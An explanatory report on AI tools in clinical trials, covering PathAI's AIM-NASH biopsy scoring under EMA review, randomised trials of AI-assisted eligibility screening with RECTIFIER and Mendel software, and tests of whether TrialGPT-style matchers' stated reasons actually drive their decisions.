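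Pathologists scoring the same biopsy often differ by a point. In one of PathAI's validation studies, pairs of pathologists gave the same slide the same score 70% of the time for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Ballooning is difficult to score because experts do not agree on which cells count as ballooned. When PathAI showed three liver specialists the same 160 small areas of tissue, the specialists reported ballooning in 44%, 58% and 69% of them. The specialist with the highest figure was counting a group of cells that the other two did not consider ballooned.

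Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. In published research that EMA cites, a second reading matched the first 55% of the time for inflammation and about 70% for the other components. Some errors are also systematic. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) notes that borderline biopsies tend to get the score that lets the patient into the trial. A patient scored too high at entry can appear to improve later, even on placebo.

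### How reading errors hide a drug's effect

Suppose that 40% of patients truly respond to a drug and 20% respond to placebo, and that the pathologist detects responses with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Out of 100 patients on the drug, the pathologist counts 32 of the 40 responders and 12 of the 60 non-responders as responders, so the observed rate is 44%. Out of 100 on placebo, the pathologist counts 16 of the 20 responders and 16 of the 80 non-responders, so the observed rate is 32% and the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 12.

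Errors of this kind multiply the true difference by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.6 here. With 100 patients in each group, the trial's power falls from about 88% to about 42%. The sponsor would need about 315 patients in each group to restore the original power.

An error rate of this size is realistic. In January 2024, PathAI answered a second round of EMA questions in another document titled *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. In its analysis of patients from two completed trials who had biopsies before and after treatment, single pathologists agreed with an expert panel 79% of the time on whether a patient's fibrosis had improved.

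Many trials reduce such errors by having two pathologists read every biopsy and a third settle disagreements. PathAI proposes replacing this panel with one pathologist who reviews the AI's scores.

### From the slide to a signed score

The laboratory scans both slides on an approved model of scanner and uploads the images. AIM-NASH then scores them in two stages. One set of neural networks labels every pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar tissue or some other feature. Another set converts this map into the four scores, taking into account how the labelled regions are arranged.

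To train the first stage, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations on more than 6,000 images of each type of slide, according to the qualification opinion (EMA gives 59 in its public announcement). To train the second, ten liver pathologists scored 1,530 slides for the activity components and 1,292 for fibrosis. PathAI had the model estimate each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, and removed that bias from the final output. Few of the fibrosis slides showed little or no scarring, with 59 at stage 0 and 172 at stage 1.

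The trial's pathologist next checks whether the sample is readable, and can ask the laboratory to cut, stain or scan it again. This check is necessary because PathAI told the agency that the algorithm returns a score whenever there is tissue on the slide. In a later study, however, seven blurred slides got no score. PathAI had not trained the algorithm on tissue from other organs or on slides with very little usable tissue. EMA considered these gaps relatively unimportant because a qualified pathologist would always be involved. The pathologist also looks for signs of other diseases.

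The pathologist reviews each of the AI's four scores. If the pathologist's judgement is within one point of the AI's score, the AI's score stands. A difference of two points or more counts as a rejection, and the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final. PathAI designed this rule to keep pathologists' individual habits from bringing back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove.

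One point is a wide margin on such short scales. A pathologist who sees stage 1 fibrosis cannot override an AI score of stage 2, even though the difference may decide whether the patient enters the trial. An improvement of one stage also counts as a success for fibrosis. For ballooning, a pathologist who considers the slide readable cannot reject an AI score of 1, because no score on the scale is two points away.

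### Accuracy with and without the pathologist

PathAI tested the full procedure on 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials that it had not used for training. Pairs of expert pathologists set the reference score for each biopsy, with a third expert to break ties. Eight other pathologists read the biopsies unaided, giving each biopsy at least three readings, and six read them with the AI's scores.

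PathAI measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the version it used, a two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement. To pass, pathologists using the AI needed a kappa against the reference no more than 0.1 below that of unaided pathologists. Because the tool would replace a panel, EMA then asked how the two compared, and PathAI added the figures in the last column below.

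| Component | One unaided pathologist | AI alone | Pathologist with AI | Three unaided pathologists combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.719 |

The AI clearly helped a single pathologist score inflammation and ballooning, the components readers find hardest. It made almost no difference to steatosis or fibrosis. On every component except ballooning, a pathologist with the AI agreed with the reference slightly less than three unaided pathologists did, though always within the 0.1 margin. PathAI advertises the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", a claim that depends on this margin. The FDA said only that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists'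 readings did.

EMA also asked why the kappas for fibrosis were lower than the 0.75 to 0.84 in earlier studies by an academic network. PathAI first answered that those studies had calculated kappa in the same way. In January 2024 it corrected this, explaining that the network had used a method that tends to produce higher values. The published opinion still contains the earlier answer, so the tool looks worse against those studies than it should.

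The strongest evidence for the tool is its consistency. It always gives the same image the same score. When three sites scanned the same slides, its scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the component. That is well above the agreement between unaided pathologists. However, only the agreement on ballooning was clearly above PathAI's target of 85%.

Pathologists who used the tool on the same 79 slides also agreed almost perfectly, with kappas above 0.9 for every component. For unaided readings of fibrosis, kappas between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.09 to 0.74. However, the one-point rule produces much of the agreement among pathologists who used the tool, because two whose own scores differ by a point may both have to sign the AI's score.

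### How often pathologists overrode the AI

In the clinical validation, pathologists disagreed with the AI by one point on 15% to 22% of slides, depending on the component. They disagreed by two points on 0.27% of slides for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis, or roughly 4 and 26 slides out of more than 1,400. Under the rule, they could reject the AI's score only when they disagreed by two points.

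The rate of one-point disagreement may be too low, because the pathologists saw the AI's score before giving an opinion. Pairs of unaided pathologists differed on 30% to 55% of slides. Automation bias could explain part of the gap. The AI's scores may also be closer to the middle of expert opinion than another pathologist's would be, which would reduce disagreement without any bias.

EMA noticed that the results were nearly the same with and without the pathologist. It accepted that human involvement had "face value" but told PathAI that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data". PathAI replied that the algorithm alone did at least as well as a pathologist, but that the pathologist would serve as quality control in real trials, which could involve a drug with a new mechanism or a different staining method. Wack (2022) had presented the same division of work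 for the company in *AI based pathology tools improve clinical evidence*, with the algorithm scoring and the pathologist checking.

The pathologist may still be useful even though the averages are nearly identical, because unreadable slides and unexpected diseases are so rare that catching one hardly changes the average. But we cannot tell from the averages whether pathologists would notice if the AI began to score a new kind of slide badly. Testing that would take an experiment like Jabbour's, with deliberately wrong scores mixed in among the correct ones. Even a pathologist who noticed an error would have no power to correct it if the score were off by only one point.

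Early fibrosis shows why this is a concern. The expert panel put 170 biopsies at stage 1. Pathologists using the AI agreed with the panel on 35% of them, compared with 60% for unaided pathologists, and scored 77 of them as stage 2 or 3. PathAI pointed out that assisted readings put 944 biopsies in stages 2 and 3, close to the panel's 943. But the panel had put 140 of those 944 in other stages, mostly one stage away.

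EMA asked how this would affect a trial's results. PathAI's analysis of patients with two biopsies found a fibrosis response in 24.4% with assisted readings and in 21.2% according to the panel, so the tool did not seem to miss responders overall. For individual patients, though, assisted readings agreed with the panel 77.7% of the time, no better than the 79% for unaided pathologists. On this evidence, the tool would not recover the statistical power a trial loses to errors in reading fibrosis. It is more likely to do so for disease resolution, where the AI raised a single pathologist's kappa from 0.370 to 0.532.

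EMA accepted the workflow but advised sponsors to check whether the AI's scores and the human scores for rejected slides show different drug effects. PathAI agreed to track one-point and two-point disagreements in future trials and to collect extra cases of mild fibrosis.

### The coloured overlays

The pathologist can switch on coloured overlays that mark where the software has found fat, inflammation, ballooning or scar tissue. These are more closely tied to the score than the post-hoc heat maps in Jabbour's study, because AIM-NASH calculates its scores from the same labelled regions that the overlays display. The pathologist can therefore check whether the software has mistaken one kind of tissue for another. The overlays do not show how the second set of networks turned those regions into a score of 1 rather than 2, which is usually what two readers would disagree about.

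PathAI asked three specialists to judge the overlays on small areas of tissue. To pass, the overlay had to mark each feature adequately in at least 85% of the areas that contained it, with the whole confidence interval above that level. Most features passed, with rates of 94% or more. Ballooning scored 87%, but its interval went down to 83%, so it failed. EMA wrote that the study was formally unsuccessful, but accepted PathAI's explanation that one specialist had a broader idea of what ballooning is. Because specialists disagree about what counts as ballooning, it is hard to score and hard to tell whether the overlay marks it correctly.

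Pathologists in the clinical validation rated how useful the overlays were when they accepted or rejected a score. They were neutral 40% to 50% of the time. They called the overlays useful or very useful about 35% of the time for steatosis and fibrosis, 38% for inflammation and 44% for ballooning. The ballooning overlay was rated highest even though it had failed its accuracy test. This could be because pathologists most want help where the task is hardest, but it also makes the ratings weak evidence of whether the overlays led to better decisions. EMA's question about the value of human supervision also applies to the overlays, since the pathologists who could use them were hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

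### Re-scoring completed trials

PathAI gave EMA five examples of trials it had re-scored with AIM-NASH. No pathologist reviewed the algorithm's scores in any of them, so the examples test the software rather than the procedure that the regulators qualified.

The main conclusion stayed the same in four of the five trials. Two of those four tested resmetirom, sold as Rezdiffra and one of two drugs approved for MASH, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. In the phase II trial, the AI found that the activity score improved by at least two points in 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% in the central pathologist's reading. Both differences were statistically significant, but the AI's was smaller. In the phase III trial, the AI counted somewhat fewer responders in every group, and its readings still supported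 the conclusion that the drug worked, although EMA could not tell how the re-scored slides had been selected.

The other two were phase II trials of semaglutide. In patients without cirrhosis, the AI readings showed a clearer relation between dose and response, partly because the lower doses looked less effective than in the pathologists' readings. In patients with cirrhosis, the AI readings confirmed that the drug had not improved fibrosis, and they gave much lower response rates for the other three components, including in the placebo group. Fewer false responses would have this effect, as the worked example suggests, but so would a stricter standard for what counts as improvement.

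The exception was FALCON 1, a phase II trial of the drug pegbelfermin in patients with stage 3 fibrosis. The primary endpoint was improvement in either fibrosis or disease activity without worsening of the other. Patients given the drug did better by both sets of scores, but the difference was statistically significant only with the AI's scores.

The pathologists' errors may have hidden a real effect in FALCON 1. But PathAI re-scored the trial after it had ended, and measuring the same patients again can push a borderline result past the significance threshold by chance. FALCON 2, which tested the same drug in patients with cirrhosis, did not meet its fibrosis endpoints. EMA was somewhat reassured because re-scoring had moved results in both directions, which suggested that the tool did not systematically favour drugs. EMA also expects the tool to give clearer evidence from trials with fewer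 patients. Re-scoring cannot confirm this, because pathologists had already chosen the patients for all five trials, and the AI might have chosen different ones.

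## Finding eligible patients: two randomised trials of AI-assisted record screening

A pathologist who uses AIM-NASH looks at every biopsy, but a hospital that uses AI to screen medical records for possible trial participants has to decide whether staff will read every record or only those the software selects. Two randomised trials tested different approaches. In a heart failure study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, staff read only the records that the AI had passed, and AI screening increased the number of patients found and enrolled. In an oncology study led by Ravi Parikh of Emory University, staff read every record, with or without the AI's findings. Having the findings made staff more accurate but saved no time.

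### How RECTIFIER screens a record

Researchers at Mass General Brigham built RECTIFIER on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to recruit for COPILOT-HF, a trial comparing two remote-care programmes for getting heart failure patients onto guideline-recommended medicines. The trial has 6 inclusion and 17 exclusion criteria. A database query can check 10 of these 23. For the other 13, someone has to read the doctors' notes to find out whether the patient has symptomatic heart failure and whether any of 12 exclusions applies, such as current chemotherapy, severe valve disease or hospice care.

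The average patient had 120 notes from the previous two years. Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, describe how the software narrows these down. It splits the notes into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each passage and each eligibility question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it picks the three passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. GPT-4 receives only the question and those passages, and answers "Yes" or "No".

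The weak point is the choice of passages, because GPT-4 cannot use a sentence it never receives. When the researchers tried shorter passages, the software could miss that a patient had already had a valve replaced and wrongly count them as having severe valve disease. It could also miss that a patient had stopped taking a drug for pulmonary hypertension. Either mistake would exclude someone who might qualify.

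Small error rates also add up, because a single wrong "Yes" to an exclusion question is enough to reject a patient. If each of the 12 exclusion questions produced a wrong "Yes" for one eligible patient in 200, the software would reject about 6% of eligible patients. This helps to explain why RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate on individual questions but had a sensitivity of 92.3% for overall eligibility. Those figures come from a test on past records that used an expert clinician's answers as the reference. At the measured rates, the software would have rejected about 89 of the 1,162 patients whom the expert considered eligible, and the study staff would have rejected about 115.

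High accuracy on individual questions is easy to achieve because most of the exclusions are rare. Only one of 1,418 patients was pregnant or breastfeeding, so software that always answered "No" would have been 99.9% accurate on that question. RECTIFIER was clearly more accurate than the staff on only one question, whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure. It was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the staff.

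The results also depended on how the researchers set up the software. Asking each question separately cost about 10 cents per patient. Combining the exclusion questions into one request cut the cost to 2 cents, but sensitivity fell to 73.7% and specificity to 77.9%. At that sensitivity, the software would have missed about 306 of the 1,162 eligible patients.

RECTIFIER returns only one word for each decision, whereas some other matchers, such as TrialGPT, also write a reason. RECTIFIER does keep links to the notes that supplied the passages given to GPT-4. A reviewer could use those links to see what information GPT-4 had, but not how it reached its answer.

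In one case from the test, a doctor had written that an older woman with obesity did not have heart failure, solely because a blood test was normal. A normal result on that test is not enough to rule out heart failure in patients with obesity. Study staff followed the note, but RECTIFIER correctly identified heart failure, and Unlu and colleagues say it is impossible to determine how GPT-4 did so. A reviewer who saw only "Yes" beside a note that contradicted it could easily have overruled the correct answer.

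### What the randomised trial found

In the randomised trial, published in JAMA in February 2025, researchers assigned 4,476 possible COPILOT-HF participants to AI-assisted or manual screening. In the manual group, staff read the records themselves. In the AI group, RECTIFIER screened the records first, and staff then reviewed those it passed. The registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, calls this step an "abbreviated final review". Patient navigators telephoned the eligible patients without knowing which group each patient was in.

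The first two rows of the table give the results from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). The last row follows from the first two.

| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
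| Enrolled in COPILOT-HF | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was the time to establish that a patient was eligible. HealthDay reports a hazard ratio of 1.78 for the AI group compared with the manual group. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group because it means eligibility was established faster.

The difference between the enrolment rates of 7.6% and 6.7% could easily be due to chance. Patients found with the AI's help were therefore about as likely to enrol as those found by staff alone, and most of the gain came from finding more of them. At the manual group's enrolment rate, 458 eligible patients would have produced about 31 participants, which accounts for 12 of the 16 extra enrolments. The similar rates also suggest that RECTIFIER's higher count did not come from passing many unsuitable patients, who would probably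 have dropped out at the next step.

The AI group's higher count was probably due mostly to speed. Both groups screened for a set period, and the software gets through records faster. With more time, the staff would presumably have found many more eligible patients too. Better accuracy cannot explain much of the difference, because RECTIFIER's sensitivity in the earlier test was only about two points above the staff's, while the AI group in the randomised trial produced 61% more eligible patients.

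Ozan Unlu, the lead author, told Mass General Brigham that AI could almost halve the time needed to complete enrolment. The ratio of 35 to 19 supports this as a best guess, but with only 54 participants, a rough calculation puts the true ratio between about 1.05 and 3.2. The time saving also depends on eligible patients continuing to arrive. A hospital with a fixed pool of patients would get through them sooner, but faster screening would not help after that.

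Enrolling eligible patients is a bigger obstacle than finding them, and screening software can do little about it. In both groups, more than 92% of the patients found eligible did not enrol, including 423 in the AI group.

The savings are also smaller than some comparisons imply. Aggarwal and Bhatt compare RECTIFIER's cost of about 11 cents per patient with an estimated $34.75 for traditional screening in a phase III trial. The 11 cents pays for running the language model, and a hospital would still pay staff to review the records it passes.

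### Patients the AI wrongly rejects

The trial could not show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER rejected, because staff did not review the records it rejected. The 458 are the patients whom both the software and the staff accepted. That count is consistent with the software missing about 38 other eligible patients, if its sensitivity was 92.3% as in the earlier test, or about 115, if its sensitivity was 80%.

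A sensitivity of 80% is plausible, since *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pooled results for tools that pick out eligibility criteria in patient records and found the same figure. The records in the earlier test may also have differed from those in the trial, since 77% of the patients in the test qualified, compared with 20.4% in the trial's AI group. The manual group's figure of 284 has the same limitation, because it leaves out anyone the staff wrongly rejected.

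If 7.6% of the missed patients had enrolled, the host trial would have lost about three participants from 38 misses and about nine from 115. A hospital that only wants to fill a trial can accept such a small loss if it has plenty of candidates.

The misses are more worrying if they fall mainly on certain groups. Unlu and colleagues warn that a language model could make more mistakes with medically underserved patients, who may see doctors less often and whose notes may reflect their doctors' biases. They found no significant differences in race, ethnicity or gender between the people who enrolled through each method, but with 54 people, only a very large difference would have shown up. The comparison also leaves out the patients the software wrongly rejected, who are the most important ones to check for bias.

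A hospital could estimate how many eligible patients were missed by having staff read a random sample of the rejected records. About 1,800 records in the AI group did not lead to an eligible patient. If 38 of those patients qualified, a sample of 200 records would contain about four of them, and if 115 qualified, about 13. Unlu and colleagues suggest a final review by a clinician before enrolment, but this would not cover the rejected patients. They also suggest regularly comparing the social circumstances of the patients the software accepts and rejects. That could reveal a skewed pattern, though someone would still have to read the records to learn whether the rejections were mistakes.

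### The oncology trial

Cancer trials have a similar recruitment problem. According to *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim report on Parikh's study, 70% of cancer patients who meet a trial's criteria are never invited to take part. The study tested software from Mendel, a California company, on the past records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer.

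Research coordinators, the staff who normally screen records for trials, extracted 13 items from each record. These covered the type and stage of cancer, earlier drug treatment, the response to treatment, and biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumour that can determine whether a drug is suitable. Each coordinator read records in blocks of 20, and the researchers randomly chose which blocks included the software's annotations. Two or three clinicians, who did not know which readings had involved the AI, set the correct answers. The main measure was the share of the 13 items that the coordinator got right.

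The final results appeared in Nature Communications in 2026. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that coordinators were right on 76% of items with the AI and 71% without it, so errors fell from about 3.8 to 3.1 per record. The software alone was less accurate than unaided staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. The combination therefore did better than either alone, which the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found to be less common than expected. Because the coordinators read every record, they could also correct mistakes that would wrongly exclude a patient.

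The accuracy of individual items differs from the accuracy of eligibility decisions, because one wrong item out of 13 can exclude a suitable patient, while several wrong items may make no difference to someone who fails another criterion. Parikh told Winship Cancer Institute that at a busy cancer centre the improvement could mean 10 to 20 more patients screened each week and at least one more patient a day offered a trial. This is a projection, as the study used past records and did not recruit anyone.

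### Where staff trusted the AI too much or too little

The benefit depended on the criterion. For biomarkers, accuracy rose from 81% to 91% with the AI. Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* also lists large improvements for cancer staging and earlier treatment. But coordinators were less accurate with the AI when assessing ECOG performance status, a scale from 0 to 5 of how well a patient manages everyday activities.

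Parikh describes two opposite problems. When the AI was badly wrong, coordinators who used it did worse than those who worked alone, which he attributes to automation bias. Coordinators who were sceptical of the AI when it was right did worse than it would have done alone, which he attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes.

A likely reason for the difference between criteria is how easily a coordinator can check the answer. A coordinator can usually read a biomarker result directly from a laboratory report. Performance status is a doctor's judgement, and the coordinator may have to infer it from the notes, for example from a mention that the patient walks to appointments. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that AI assistance helps when it makes an answer easier to verify. However, the trial did not test this explanation, and the software itself may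 also have been much worse at assessing performance status.

The two problems are hard to correct together. Suppose coordinators working alone get a criterion right in 80 of 100 records. If the AI is right in 95, and the coordinators wrongly overrule it in ten records and correct three of its five mistakes, they get 88 right, which is better than working alone but worse than leaving the AI's answers unchanged. If the AI is right in only 50, and the coordinators accept all of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, they get 75 right, which is worse than working alone. Telling staff to be more sceptical would help with the less accurate AI but worsen results with the more accurate one.

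Advice on how far to trust the AI for each criterion is therefore more useful than general advice about trust. A hospital could display the AI's answers for biomarkers and have staff judge performance status unaided. To choose which answers to display, it needs to know how accurate the AI alone, staff alone, and staff using the AI are on each criterion. Average accuracy can rise by five points even if the AI makes staff less accurate on one criterion.

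Neither trial shows whether explanations would correct these mistakes. Both compared screening with and without AI, but neither compared staff who saw the AI's answers with an explanation to staff who saw the same answers without one. The improvement on biomarkers could have come from seeing the answer, seeing where to look, or both.

### The time saving that disappeared

The final results of the oncology study do not support the claim that AI assistance also saved time. That claim appears in some accounts and fits an interim analysis presented in 2024, when the researchers had results for 74 of a planned 400 patients.

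| | Interim analysis, 2024 | Final report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 74 | 355 |
| Accuracy, staff alone | 76.7% | 71% |
| Accuracy, staff with AI | 78.7% | 76% |
| Time per record, staff alone | 43.9 minutes | about 37 minutes |
| Time per record, staff with AI | 34.1 minutes | about 37 minutes |

The interim saving of nearly ten minutes was only borderline significant, and it came from two coordinators, so one person's habits could have had a large effect. The accuracy result changed in the other direction. At the interim stage, the AI's two-point advantage showed that staff were not meaningfully less accurate with the AI, but not that they were more accurate.

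Clinical Trials Arena reported in 2024 that Mendel had announced "more accurate and quicker" screening. Two years later, Qian still cited a randomised study by Guido and colleagues as showing that human-AI teams matched the accuracy of manual review in substantially less time. This citation seems to refer to the interim results of Parikh's trial, because Guido is one of Parikh's co-authors and the description matches those results. The final report covers almost five times as many patients and should replace them.

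Parikh thinks that coordinators spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work, and that this may help prevent over-reliance. His reading is reasonable, but the results for performance status show that the checking was not always effective.

To get most of the speed of the heart failure study and some of the protection of the oncology study, a hospital could have staff check the records the AI accepts and a random sample of those it rejects. Neither study tested this.

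### Funding and the outcome neither trial measured

People with a financial interest in AI screening were involved in both studies. Mendel funded the oncology study, although Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. In *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues), Parikh discloses stock in Mendel, consulting work for the company and research funding from it to his institution.

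The records, too, came from Mendel's own database. According to DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a patient needed at least five documents there to be included. The study therefore provides little evidence about patients with very sparse records, who may be the hardest to screen correctly.

The Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, a group within Mass General Brigham, funded the heart failure study. The study's two senior authors, Samuel Aronson and Alexander Blood, hold leading positions in the group. Aronson, Blood and Unlu also hold recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare. Microsoft provided free access to GPT-4 for the earlier test on past records but had no part in the analysis, according to Mass General Brigham.

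These interests are a good reason to want independent replication, but the results still have value. In the heart failure study, the navigators who telephoned patients did not know how each patient had been screened. In the oncology study, the clinicians who set the correct answers did not know which readings had used the AI. The final report on that study also no longer supported a time saving that the funder had already advertised.

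Neither study measured whether better screening makes a trial more likely to succeed. The oncology study had no host trial, and the heart failure study followed patients only as far as enrolment in COPILOT-HF. Faster enrolment could keep a trial from closing with too few participants. However, COPILOT-HF compares ways of delivering established treatments, and patients may respond differently to an invitation to try an experimental drug.

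Researchers would need to randomise whole trials to measure the effect of AI screening on trial failure, because a single host trial can succeed or fail only once. Suppose 30% of trials close early for lack of participants and AI screening reduces this to 20%. A study with the usual 80% power would need about 290 trials with AI screening and 290 without it to detect the difference.

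## Language models that give reasons for eligibility: tests of whether the reasons drive the decision

Unlike RECTIFIER, matching systems such as TrialGPT give written reasons for their eligibility decisions. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers from Stanford University and three other institutions tested whether such reasons drive the decisions. They changed patients' records so that the stated reason for rejection no longer applied, then ran the software again. The decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system.

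### How TrialGPT judges each criterion

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced TrialGPT in 2024. Given a patient description, it narrows a registry to plausible trials and goes through each trial's inclusion and exclusion criteria. For every criterion, the language model writes a short reason, lists the numbers of the sentences it relied on, and chooses a label such as "included", "excluded" or "not enough information". The software then combines the labels into a score to rank the trials.

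The Stanford group reproduces TrialGPT's output for a ten-year-old boy with signs of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. For a criterion that required symptoms of the condition, TrialGPT wrote that the boy snored, had pauses in his breathing and was sleepy in class, cited two sentences and chose "included". For another that required a stable medical history, it cited nothing and chose "not enough information". A trial nurse could check both answers in seconds.

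A simpler matcher rejected the same boy because of his age, although none of the trial's nine listed criteria mentions age. A nurse who compared that reason with the protocol would see the mistake at once. MSK-MATCH, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, also links its predictions to the source text, which makes this kind of checking easier.

The original TrialGPT has been tested once at an outside hospital. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) adapted it to run on a small language model inside UT Health San Antonio and searched for patients for a single trial. Experts judged 11 of 149 patients eligible. TrialGPT found nine of them and wrongly passed three others. Two had Lewy body disease, which the software mistook for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and the third had a recent heart problem that the protocol excluded. A reviewer could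 catch all three errors by checking the notes. The two eligible patients it missed scored just below the cut-off, so a reviewer who saw only the matches would not find them.

A trial screener working by hand found only four of the 11 eligible patients. Syed and colleagues made this comparison on 55 patients they had picked using TrialGPT's scores. That selection could have missed eligible patients with very low scores, but all 11 were in the group. The comparison is still imprecise because it covers one trial and only 11 eligible patients.

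### TrialGPT 2.0 in clinical use

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrialGPT 2.0, a later version by the original developers, judges each trial as a whole, which makes it about three times as fast as the earlier version. It lists the facts in the patient's favour, the facts against and the missing information, and adds a written rationale, a fit score from 0 to 100 and a confidence estimate. A fit score above 90 makes the trial "Highly Recommended", and one below 80 makes it "Low Fit".

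The new version also covers whether a doctor would suggest a trial to a patient who qualifies for it. The doctor may not, for instance because standard treatment is better, so each hospital supplies a policy on which trials to favour.

The original TrialGPT calculated its score from the labels on individual criteria, so a reader could trace a low score to particular labels. In TrialGPT 2.0, the language model produces the score and the reasons together, and no fixed rule derives one from the other, so the link between them is looser.

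Fang and colleagues tested the effect on reviewers at the National Cancer Institute. Two clinicians each judged 100 patients against nine cancer trials, using the software for half of the patients. With it, the average decision time per patient fell from 130 seconds to 58, not counting time spent reading the patient's notes. Accuracy hardly changed, as the clinicians agreed with the consensus on 94.0% of the 900 judgements made with the software and 94.2% of those made without it. The software's own judgements matched the consensus 89.0% of the time. The consensus was based partly on the two clinicians' judgements, so the clinicians' figures are probably somewhat high.

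The clinicians did make fewer of the most serious errors with the software. Without it, they recommended 14 clearly unsuitable trials and ruled out two clearly suitable ones. With it, they recommended one clearly unsuitable trial and ruled out four clearly suitable ones. The drop from 14 to one is encouraging, but the two extra wrong rejections could easily be due to chance. The clinicians saw both the written reasons and the score, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

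The developers then tried TrialGPT 2.0 with a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases, at the University of Illinois Cancer Center. The board reviewed 27 patients from February to July 2026. Staff searched for trials in the usual way while the software produced its own list, and the clinicians chose from both. Of the 54 trials they recommended, 37 came only from the software, nine only from staff and eight from both. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

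Those ten extra patients are the best evidence so far that such a tool finds options people miss. But nobody recorded whether the patients enrolled, and the board had to sift through the 339 trials the software proposed, about 13 per patient. The clinicians recommended 45, considered 282 possible but not worth recommending, and found 12 unsuitable.

In three cases, only staff found the recommended trials, because the software had applied the criteria too literally. One trial was for patients with untreated lung cancer, and the software ruled it out because the patient's record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that doctors had given that chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer was effectively untreated. A stated reason such as "prior chemotherapy" would help a specialist spot this kind of error, provided someone looks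 at the trials the software rejects.

The developers also tested the software on the past cases of 188 patients from the University of Illinois and three other organisations. For 91% of the patients, the list of top trials contained at least one that clinicians would recommend. The clinicians judged only trials that the software had rated "Highly Recommended", so this figure does not measure how many good trials the software missed.

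TrialGPT 2.0 is available to the participating sites through a web page and takes about 22 seconds per patient. Thirteen reviewers gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, but only 3.9 each for making them more confident in their decisions and for saving time. Its highest rating, 4.9, was for "content safety", which meant only that the reviewers had seen no violent, offensive or otherwise harmful text.

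### Changing the record to test the reason

An invented patient, Mr Hale, illustrates how the Stanford group's test works. He is 62 and has diabetes. A trial accepts people aged 18 to 75 with a kidney filtration rate of at least 45, an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of at least 7%, and no heart attack in the past six months. Mr Hale's filtration rate is 38. His notes contain no HbA1c result and no record of a heart attack. The matcher rejects him and gives his kidney function as the reason.

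A language model now rewrites his record with the smallest changes that remove this obstacle. It might raise the filtration rate to 52 and delete a remark about failing kidneys. Another model checks that the new record is realistic, removes the stated obstacle and adds no new one. The matcher then reads the edited record from the beginning.

If the model accepts Mr Hale, the decision has changed as the reason implied. If it rejects him again, this time because he has no HbA1c result, the first reason was incomplete, since that result was also missing from the original record. A coordinator who had told Mr Hale to come back when his kidney function improved would have misled him.

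The researchers ran this test on several matchers that rely on a language model for the whole decision. The table shows how often a rejection changed to an acceptance. The last column shows this rate corrected for faulty edits, based on a clinician's review of a small sample.

| Matcher | Edited records tested | Decisions that flipped | After clinician correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
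| TrialGPT (original method), GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| Single prompt that asks what would need to change, GPT-4.1 | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM, an earlier published matcher, GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% |

Asking the model directly which changes would make the patient eligible raised the rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1, so using a stronger model evidently does not solve the problem by itself. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

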